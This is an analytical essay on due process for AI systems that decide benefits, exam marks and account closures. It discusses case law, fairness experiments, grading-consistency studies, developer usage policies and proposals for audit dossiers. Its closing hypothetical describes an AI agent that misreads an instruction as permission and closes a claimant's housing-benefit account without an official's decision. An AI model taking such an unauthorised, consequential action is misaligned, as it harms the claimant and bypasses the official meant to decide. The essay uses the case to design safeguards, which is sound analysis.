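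Lazar also considers whether accuracy matters more than explanation. Most patients would choose a treatment that works over a less effective one that doctors understand better. Lazar agrees, but attributes this to special features of medicine: trials can show that the treatment works, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to recover. A benefits office that has promised the treasury savings doesn't share the claimant's interests in the same way. It may also be impossible to check a prediction. If a judge jails a defendant because software predicts he will reoffend, nobody can observe what he would have done on release.

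This supports the third premise for most decisions about benefits, accounts and liberty, but less clearly for diagnosis. An autonomous eye test that leads only to a referral may need little more than proof that it works and a specialist who can correct it. If an insurer then uses the result to raise premiums, the insurer's interests conflict with the patient's, and the case for further safeguards is much stronger.

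### The three factors in *Mathews v. Eldridge*

George Eldridge had received disability benefits for four years when the authorities decided, from a questionnaire and medical reports, that he was no longer disabled. They let him respond in writing before they stopped the payments, but not at an oral hearing. In upholding this procedure, the Supreme Court set out three factors for deciding what process the constitution requires:

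1. **The person's interest.** This includes what she stands to lose, how badly she needs it and how long she may have to do without it.
2. **The risk of error and the value of a safeguard.** A court considers how likely the existing procedure is to take something away wrongly, and how far a different one would reduce that risk.
3. **The government's interest.** This includes the public purpose of the decision, and the money and staff time that the safeguard would require.

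The Court thought a hearing before benefits stopped would add little in disability cases because they depended mainly on written medical reports. It also distinguished disability benefits from the welfare payments in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, because people could receive disability benefits without being poor. Justice William Brennan noted in dissent that Eldridge's family had lost their home to foreclosure after his payments stopped.

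Suppose 8% of a benefits office's refusals are wrong, and each wrong refusal costs the claimant $4,000. Having a second officer phone the claimant would cut the error rate to 5%. That would prevent three wrong refusals in every 100, so each call would be worth 0.03 × $4,000 = $120. If a call costs $90, its benefit exceeds its cost by $30.

Small changes in these assumptions can reverse the result:

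| Error rate without the call | With the call | Loss from each error | Value of the call per case | Worth $90? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 5% | $4,000 | $120 | Yes |
| 8% | 6% | $4,000 | $80 | No |
| 8% | 5% | $2,500 | $75 | No |
| 8% | 5% | $6,000, including the cost of an eviction | $180 | Yes |

The office may not know which row applies to it. If it audited 500 random refusals from before the change and 500 from after, and found error rates of 8% and 5%, the margin of error on the three-point difference would be about three points, so the call might have removed most of the errors or almost none. A bigger sample would narrow the range but cost more.

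### When one correction helps thousands

Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, argues that courts using the *Mathews* test will undervalue the safeguards that automated systems most need. The test assumes that a new procedure costs roughly the same each time it is used. For example, a school that gives every suspended pupil a full hearing pays for one at each suspension. But once an expert has found a software fault and a programmer has corrected it, later claimants benefit at almost no extra cost.

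Suppose a claimant wants an expert to examine the program that counted her two paydays as one month's earnings. The expert charges $60,000 and has a one in five chance of finding a fault. That is far too much to spend over a single $4,000 benefit. But if the fault would cause 100 wrongful refusals over the next year, the examination has an expected value of 0.2 × 100 × $4,000 = $80,000 in that year alone. A court that considers only her case would count the full cost but very little of the examination's value.

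Another reason to treat automated decisions differently, according to Citron, is that programmers can change the law by accident. Colorado's benefits system applied income and asset limits to breast cancer patients on Medicaid, although federal and state law allowed no such limits. It also made officials ask people applying for food stamps whether they were beggars. An agency would normally have to publish rules like these and invite comments before adopting them, but the software applied them before the public could see them.

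Citron's remedies include testing the software on difficult invented cases and keeping a record of the rules it applies to each claim. Hearing officers would also have to explain how far they relied on its output. These proposals suit status-changing systems particularly well because a benefits program that misstates a rule applies the wrong version to claimants until someone corrects it, whereas a pupil misinformed by a tutor's chatbot can still look up the correct rule.

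### Who pays for the safeguards

Safeguards use money that could have gone to claimants. The Court in *Mathews* warned that the cost of protecting people who turn out not to qualify may fall on those who do. In the example, phoning 10,000 claimants at $90 each costs $900,000, enough to pay 225 people $4,000 each. The calls prevent 300 wrongful losses of $4,000, so claimants as a group are better off. If the calls prevented only 200, the money would do more good as benefits.

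Delay can also hurt people whose claims are valid. If an office holds every application for three weeks so that someone can review it, everyone who qualifies has to wait, including those the system would have approved at once. Justice Hugo Black predicted in his *Goldberg* dissent that a government that couldn't stop payments quickly would take longer to start them.

An office can avoid much of this delay by reviewing only refusals, as in Medicare's WISeR programme, but that doesn't help if reviewers work slowly and most people face refusal. The fourth premise therefore holds for only some safeguards. A $90 call may be worth making for a $4,000 benefit, and a $60,000 expert may be worth hiring for a shared program, but neither would be worth it for a one-point coursework error.

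### What the arithmetic leaves out

The calculation values $4,000 the same for a rich claimant and a poor one, although only the poor one may lose her home without it. It also leaves out loss of standing. A refusal for high earnings and a finding of fraud may cost two people the same amount of money, but the finding of fraud also marks someone as dishonest. An office could add a sum for that harm, but any figure would be hard to defend.

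Within months of the *Mathews* decision, the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw criticised its approach for treating process mainly as a way to avoid error and neglecting values such as dignity and equality. Someone can have reason to want a hearing even if it won't change the result, because a hearing makes the institution answer to her in person. A focus on error also leaves out legitimacy, because if an office had no legal power to let a program refuse claims, a very low error rate wouldn't give it that power.

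The Court described due process as flexible, held that financial cost alone isn't decisive, and gave weight to officials' own judgement about fair procedures. It did not multiply probabilities by dollars. Judges have to balance factors that have no common unit, and two careful judges can reach different results. The arithmetic is still useful because it makes anyone who calls a safeguard too expensive, or obviously necessary, state how many errors they expect it to prevent.

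### Do safeguards make decisions seem fairer?

Experiments can test whether people feel that an institution has treated them fairly, which is part of what the arithmetic omits. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 267 people saw a loan decision with different combinations of explanations, human oversight and the chance to contest it. Explanations improved ratings of how fairly the lender had informed the applicant, and the chance to contest improved ratings of how fair the procedure was. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight made a difference.

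Other studies suggest that people do care about human involvement, at least in some settings. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that participants considered a human judge fairer than an AI judge. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave decisions that people could understand. Participants seemed to prefer humans mostly because they believed a human would be more accurate and thorough. If so, that preference might fade as people come to trust machines more.

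*What's the Appeal?* (Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues, 2022) asked people to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. They preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. This may be compatible with the loan study, because a reviewer who listens to someone's case offers more than a statement that a human oversees the system. But all three are difficult to offer together when thousands of people appeal.

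Explanations don't consistently make decisions seem fairer. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) compared several styles of explanation for decisions about matters such as loans and insurance. The style affected people's judgements mainly when they saw more than one. In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019), an algorithm divided goods among groups of participants. Explaining the division sometimes made it seem less fair, but it consistently seemed fairer when the group could adjust it. An explanation can give someone a good reason to object, so a lower fairness rating doesn't always mean that the explanation failed.

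People's judgements of fairness also depend heavily on whether the decision favours them. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, found that participants rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and that this mattered more than being told the algorithm was very biased against certain groups. An office that surveyed all its claimants could therefore get good fairness ratings because it approved most of them, and it would learn more from those it had refused.

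These experiments support requiring reasons and appeals more consistently than requiring routine human oversight. But the participants weren't losing their own benefits, university places or livelihoods. Their ratings also measure legitimacy only in Abiri's sense, which is people's belief that an institution is using its power rightfully. Lazar argues that an institution can have that trust and still lack the right to decide.

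People can rate a procedure as fairer for letting them speak, even when what they say cannot affect the decision. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Kanfer and Earley had an experimenter set goals for participants' work. Some participants could give their opinion before the experimenter decided, some could do so only afterwards, when it could not change the goals, and others had no say. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure as fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it as fairer than those who never spoke did. A benefits office could therefore improve its fairness ratings by adding an appeal form, even if appeals never changed its decisions.

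## What should be required of the model, and what of the institution using it?

A requirement for status-changing outputs is useful only if it falls on a party that can meet it, which may be the model, its developer or the institution. A model can mark its output as a draft, but it can't give a refused claimant someone to appeal to. A benefits office can hear the appeal, while changes to how the model is trained have to come from its developer.

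### What the model can do

A model's instructions often don't show whether it is authorised to decide. "Mark this script" could come from a tutor, from an examiner who wants a draft, or from a results system. The safer default is a provisional finding, such as "I make the total 38, which is below the pass mark", unless the institution's instructions authorise the model to issue results. Likewise, a system that only drafts letters shouldn't write "Your benefit has ended" before an official has ended it. The sentence would be false, and a claimant who read it might give notice on her flat.

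OpenAI already has a rule close to this. In a passage about professional advice, its *Usage policies* (2026) forbid customers from stating or implying that the AI itself holds credentials or authorization.

But careful wording has no effect if a payments system takes "not entitled" from one field and doesn't process the comment box that marks it as provisional. Staff may also stop noticing a caveat that appears on every output. And an office could use the caveat to disown results it acts on every day, much as the tax office disowned its letter to Mr Pintarich.

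A model should also report missing evidence as missing. It should write "The file contains no payslip for May" rather than "The claimant failed to provide her May payslip", because a clerk may have scanned the payslip into someone else's file. Michigan's MiDAS system went further and treated unanswered messages as grounds for finding fraud.

Statements of uncertainty help if they identify the cases most likely to be wrong or unstable. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a probability with each verdict, on whether chemistry answers met marking criteria. Over five runs, 2.9% of its verdicts changed at least once, and all of those had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6. An exam board could send answers in that range to an examiner. A modest tone is much weaker evidence of reliability. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias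 and Decision Inconsistency* (2026), language models scored far higher than human experts on a measure of intellectual humility (41 against 29), but were still inconsistent about who should get disability benefits.

### How often does the same file get a different answer?

Two candidates who hand in the same script should get the same mark. Language models don't guarantee this, because they usually choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is, but not every model lets users set it to zero.

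In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), OpenAI models each graded 23 students' programming homework five times. GPT-4.1, at zero temperature, gave 15 of the students the same score every time, and no student's score varied by more than one point. GPT-5, which required a temperature of 1, gave only three students the same score every time, and one student's scores varied by five points. An institution therefore can't assume that upgrading to a newer model will make its marking more consistent.

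More recent models also give the same work different scores. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), seven models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each graded submissions three times. The three scores differed by almost 4 percentage points on average and were identical for only 12% of submissions. A difference of that size could decide whether a student two points from the pass mark passes.

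Details that shouldn't matter can also change the answer:

- **Writing style.** *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) compared versions of the same complaint in different styles. Two versions got different decisions about money 3.8% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 6.3% of the time with GPT-5-mini. Using graded scores instead of labels made the scores steadier but barely changed how often the remedies differed, because a small difference still matters at the cutoff.
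- **Other people's work.** *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) found that a model's grades shifted when it marked submissions one after another in the same chat. A student's mark could therefore depend on whose work came before hers.
- **The evidence it cites.** In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026), researchers ran 70 prompts five times each. One model changed its verdict on 11 of them but cited a different passage on 23. A refused applicant might spend weeks rebutting a passage that the model wouldn't have cited on another run.

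These studies used different tasks and measures, so their percentages can't be compared directly, and several of the studies were small. But they all indicate that running a model once and recording the result can make someone's status depend partly on chance.

### Consistent and wrong

The largest of these studies suggests that differences in harshness between models are a bigger problem than randomness. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark 977 Brazilian practice essays on a 1,000-point scale, three times each, and 11 of them mark 1,400 American essays. Most of the models were consistent enough that averaging repeated scores added little, but the most lenient averaged 30 points above the human marks and the harshest 189 below, a gap of 219.

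A common way to choose a marking model is to check how well its scores correlate with human markers' scores. This mostly measures whether the model and the markers rank essays in a similar order. All 12 models had similar correlations, between 0.47 and 0.56, but one was 219 points harsher than another. A board that looked only at correlation would miss this difference.

With a pass mark of 600, one harsh model wrongly failed 56% of all the essays, judged against human marks. Sunkavalli then corrected the model's scores by their average difference from human marks on 100 essays. Wrongful fails dropped to 10%, but wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%, so the model still misclassified about a quarter of the essays. The human marks came from websites that correct practice essays, so some of the errors may be the human markers'. On one set of American essays, though, a trained marker wrongly failed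 only 4% by a second marker's standard, while the typical uncorrected model wrongly failed 66%.

Changing the version of a model can shift everyone's marks at once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the Brazilian essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5, enough to make a school's pupils look much worse from one year to the next even if their writing hadn't changed. All five version changes in the study shifted the marks significantly. One model was also retired by its provider partway through. Rewording the instructions could also change which of two models marked more harshly. About 95% of pairs kept the same order in Portuguese, but only about 78% did in English.

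Human assessors also disagree. In the disability study, physicians and psychologists seemed to understand "basic life needs" differently. But a harsh model may affect more people than a harsh examiner, because it may mark every script instead of a few hundred.

The model can't fix most of this. The institution has to keep to one version of the model, use the lowest temperature available, start a fresh chat for each file and test the results against human marks. It should also re-mark a fixed set of scripts whenever the version might have changed. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five version changes, but the smallest change, of 19 points, needed about 100.

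### What developers require of their customers

The three developers compared here all restrict customers' use of their models for high-stakes decisions without human involvement. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which took effect on 12 November, is the most detailed and covers 11 areas, including credit, insurance, employment, exams that determine graduation or admission, and "suspension and termination" of public benefits. In these areas, a qualified person with the power to change the AI's recommendation must meaningfully review it before anyone acts on it, and the customer must tell the affected person that AI produced it.

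This seems to widen the rule considerably. Anthropic's earlier *usage policy update* limited the requirements to outputs that consumers see and excluded dealings between businesses. The new requirements apply to anyone who uses the company's models for such recommendations, although Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of its changes as clarifications.

| Developer | Which decisions need a human | Must the customer tell the affected person about the AI? | Can a fully favourable decision skip review? |
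|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Recommendations in 11 listed areas, reviewed by a qualified person | Yes, but without having to name the model or developer | Yes, for granting benefits and for some health and insurance decisions |
| **OpenAI** | "High-stakes actions" in areas such as education, housing, credit and essential government services | The policy contains no general duty | Probably not, since the rule covers any action that materially affects access to such services |
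| **Google** | Automated decisions that materially harm someone's rights in areas such as housing and social welfare | No, but the customer may not deceive people by claiming that only a human wrote the output | Yes, because the rule covers only harmful decisions |

The policies also use different words for the human's role. OpenAI requires human "review", while Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) requires only "supervision", which could mean someone watching a dashboard of approvals. OpenAI's *using operator in line with our policies*, which contains separate rules for ChatGPT agent, uses the even looser term "involvement". Only Anthropic's policy specifies what the reviewer must be able to do.

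Anthropic's exemption for favourable decisions resembles the design of Medicare's WISeR programme, in which clinicians review denials but not approvals. A partial award doesn't qualify for the exemption, so an agent could grant a full benefit without review but not a reduced one. The policy also exempts a model that applies "a fixed rule, formula, or algorithm" without judging the individual. This makes sense for adding up marks, but Robodebt and the program that miscounted paydays also applied fixed formulas. Someone harmed by a bad formula may get less protection than someone harmed by a bad judgement.

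Anthropic's review and disclosure requirements also exempt internal summaries that aren't themselves the final recommendation. This exemption could apply to a summary of an asylum case that leaves out an arrest. The requirements don't appear to cover ordinary takedowns either, because Anthropic's list of covered uses doesn't include removing posts or suspending users' accounts.

### Can developers enforce these rules?

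Anthropic monitors use of its models and can warn customers or slow, suspend or end their access. OpenAI can also withdraw access, and lets customers appeal. Google's help page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes how the company detects misuse with automated tools and human reviewers, then sends notices and may impose restrictions. The page's examples of misuse include fraud and privacy violations but not automated decisions. None of these documents reports how often the company has penalised a customer for skipping human review.

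Detection is hard because the evidence is in the customer's office. A developer may see a model recommend 5,000 refusals overnight, but not whether trained officers spend the next week reading them or one officer approves them all in a morning. If an office downloads a model and runs it on its own hardware, as the medical device study did with Google's Gemma 4, the developer may see nothing.

It is also hard for the people affected to complain to the AI company. OpenAI and Google offer appeals to users who lose access, but not to people those users have refused. Under Anthropic's policy, a claimant should learn that AI was involved, but not necessarily which company made it, so she may not know which one to contact.

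All three companies can make exceptions. Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate, and government offices issue many of the decisions that matter most here. Abiri objects more broadly that the public does not write a private company's rules, however good those rules are. A developer's policy can still be useful where the law has no rule yet, and a company can withdraw access faster than a court can hear a case. But such a policy is a poor substitute for a legal duty that the affected person can enforce.

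### When should an institution delegate to AI at all?

American administrative law has long dealt with a similar problem, because Congress gives power to agencies whose expertise it can't match and whose aims may drift from its own. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws lessons from that law for using AI to govern AI. Caputo calls the analysis preliminary, and applying it to benefits and grades goes beyond its original subject, but most of the lessons carry over well.

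When Congress delegates power to an agency, it must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. An AI agent told to "close accounts where appropriate" has no such principle. It would have one if told to "propose closure if average income over six months exceeds 1,600, leaving out one-off gifts", and an outsider could check whether it followed that rule. Some decisions may be too important to delegate. American courts expect Congress to authorise an agency explicitly on very important questions, and an institution could similarly keep findings of fraud for people.

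The AI should also have to give its real reasons and consider the whole file. Affected people should have a say in the rules, since tenants may know things about irregular income that programmers don't. Caputo also argues that relying on someone else's greater competence can be sensible. If an institution refuses to delegate anything, its claimants may wait longer and get worse decisions.

The comparison has weaknesses. Congress can question an agency's head under oath and cut the agency's budget, but neither control would work on a model. Courts have also been reluctant to enforce some of these limits. Caputo notes that the Supreme Court recently declined to revive the doctrine that restricts what Congress may delegate. An institution that adopted only the phrase "intelligible principle" would therefore have a weak safeguard.

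### A dossier on each system

In the longer article on administrative law, Caputo proposes three changes for American agencies that use AI. None is law yet, though the first builds on existing federal guidance.

An agency would have to keep a "Model and System Dossier" on any AI system it relies on in making rules or deciding cases. The dossier would record what the system decides, what data it uses, how well it performs for different groups, how testers tried to make it fail, how the agency monitors it, and whether human reviewers actually use their power to disagree with it. It would also contain a log of changes, the name of whoever is responsible, and any limits the vendor has placed on disclosure. The dossier would need to be detailed for a system that recommends refusing disability benefits, but a system that sorts the post wouldn't need one.

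The dossier would become part of the record that courts review, so a claimant could argue that the agency never tested the system on people with irregular pay. That would have helped Houston's teachers, whose district never checked their scores. Caputo would let courts examine trade secrets confidentially, and argues that a system too secret for anyone to evaluate shouldn't decide people's rights.

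Vendors can update a model without changing its name, so a dossier may be incomplete for reasons outside the agency's control. In the main tests of Jev, researchers requested "jev-latest" and didn't log which version they got, though a separate study that day did log it. An agency that buys a model under a name like this can't keep an accurate log of changes unless its contract requires the vendor to announce them.

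The broader objection is that agencies already produce too much paper. Caputo replies that one audit can serve many decisions, so the cost of oversight should grow more slowly than the work it covers. Suppose a full dossier and audit cost 200,000. That is 2 per claim for an office with 100,000 claims, but 400 per claim for one with 500, so small offices would have to share systems and audits. Caputo accepts that if audit costs rise as fast as the complexity of the models, the dossier will only add paperwork and the proposal will have failed.

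### When an update changes the rule

Suppose an agency updates its model, which now gives less weight to work history and more to medical evidence, but leaves its regulations the same. Some applicants who would have qualified before the update now don't. Caputo argues that the agency has in effect amended its rule and should follow some of the procedure that an amendment requires.

An agency would judge whether an update is "material" by looking at whether it alters how often the system approves claims, which factors drive the results, how different groups fare, or the system's basic design. If the update is material, the agency would have to update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects. These duties are lighter than a full round of public comments, although Caputo would apply the existing amendment process where an update changes the operative standard. The 133-point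 drop between two versions of Claude Sonnet would be material for any exam with a fixed pass mark.

If a two-point rise in refusals triggers notice, four updates that each add 1.5 points could raise refusals by six points without any notice. The agency should therefore compare each version with the last one that went through the procedure, not just with the one before. Notice could also delay repairs. An update that stops a program from miscounting paydays changes many outcomes, and nobody should have to wait a month for it. An exception for urgent corrections would help, but an agency might then call every update a correction.

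### Deference that depends on audits

Caputo's third proposal is that judges reviewing a decision an agency made with AI should presume its technical parts were reasonable if the agency kept a proper dossier, tested and monitored its system, and got independent confirmation. An agency that skipped these steps would face more sceptical review. Judges would only have to check whether competent people had examined the neural network, not understand it themselves.

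A claimant could defeat the presumption by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests missed, but not by asserting that AI is untrustworthy. That is reasonable to ask of a company with its own experts, but much less reasonable to ask of someone facing eviction. She would still need to be allowed to show that the agency got her income wrong, whatever the audit found.

Caputo's proposal depends on the auditors, because agencies that could earn deference through a lenient auditor would have a reason to look for one. Caputo would combine units inside each agency with outside bodies such as the Government Accountability Office and inspectors general, and add a central review of the most important systems. Caputo acknowledges that internal auditors can miss the same problems as the teams they check. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for instance, finds fewer errors in its claims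 than its inspector general does.

Even a successful challenge might not restore anyone's payments at once. Caputo points out that cancelling every decision a flawed system has made could leave the status of millions of people unresolved, including many the flaw never affected. A court might instead leave the decisions standing while the agency fixes the problem, but wrongly refused claimants would then go without money until it did. Caputo thinks cancellation may be necessary if the system systematically refused eligible people.

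### An AI agent that can close a housing-benefit account

Suppose a housing office gives an AI agent the tools to read files, write findings, send letters and close accounts, and tells it to "complete this month's reviews". One claimant receives 600 a month towards her rent. To keep it, she must have an average monthly income of no more than 1,600 over six months, and the regulations exclude one-off gifts from that average. She earned 1,500 each month. In April her sister sent her 4,000 for their father's funeral.

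The agent counts the 4,000 as income, so her total becomes 13,000 instead of 9,000 and her average becomes 2,167 instead of 1,500. The agent closes the account, and the next rent payment doesn't go out.

A rule about provisional wording would not have prevented the closure, because the agent closed the account by running a command. The office's software could have prevented it by accepting that command only with a decision number generated through an official's own login. The agent could then have proposed a closure but not carried it out, even if it misread "complete" as permission. This is probably the cheapest safeguard in the example, and it doesn't depend on the model behaving well. All three developers' policies would require some human involvement before the closure, but the policies alone would not block the command.

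The official now has to decide whether to approve the closure. If the agent writes only "average income 2,167, limit 1,600", she may well approve it, since the calculation is correct. If it writes "includes one transfer of 4,000 from a person with the same surname; nothing in the file explains it", she has a reason to phone the claimant. The claimant mentions the funeral, and the official rejects the closure. This works only if the official has time to phone and the claimant answers.

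Repeating the assessment could also expose the problem. Suppose the agent counts the gift as income in 60% of runs, and the runs are independent. A single run gives her a 60% chance of a wrong finding. If the office runs the file five times and sends it to an official whenever the results differ, the chance that an official sees it is 1 − 0.6⁵ − 0.4⁵, or about 91%. But if the agent makes the mistake every time, all five results will match and the file won't be sent to an official.

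Perhaps the previous version of the model left gifts out, and an update caused the error. The office can check this by running a fixed set of old files through both versions, but only if some of the files contain gifts. If one file in 100 does, a random set of 50 has a 61% chance of containing none, and a set of 200 has a 13% chance. The office should therefore add files with gifts, irregular pay and other known difficulties. If the test shows a change, Caputo's trigger would require notice, or the office could reject the update.

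If the closure goes through anyway, the claimant needs a letter that mentions the 4,000 and someone who can reopen the account. The dossier would help her adviser ask whether the office had tested the agent on gifts. Abiri argues that remedies should fix the rule as well as the outcome, which here means searching for every other account the agent closed after counting a gift.

| Failure | What could stop it | When that doesn't work |
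|---|---|---|
| The agent closes the account without authority | Software that requires an official's decision number | The agent can use an official's login |
| A letter announces a closure that nobody has decided | Provisional wording, and a block on sending drafts | Staff send the draft by mistake |
| The finding hides the unexplained transfer | A duty to state missing evidence | The agent doesn't recognise that anything is missing |
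| The result depends on which run the office used | Repeated runs, with disagreements sent to an official | Every run makes the same mistake |
| An update changes how the agent treats gifts | A fixed set of test files and a trigger for notice | The test files contain no gifts |
| The official approves without looking | Audits of approved cases | The office doesn't carry them out |
| A wrong closure takes effect | Reasons and an appeal | The claimant doesn't appeal, or loses her home first |

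These requirements would not prevent every failure. If the regulations counted gifts as income, the agent, the official and the auditor could all do their jobs perfectly and the claimant would still lose her benefit because of a gift toward her father's funeral. If the regulations were unclear and everyone, including the courts, misread them in the same way, the tests would be based on the wrong answers, and she would be in the same position as the Dutch parents before 2019. And if her sister had labelled the transfer "wages" as a joke and the claimant was too ill to answer the phone, a careful official could reasonably close the account.
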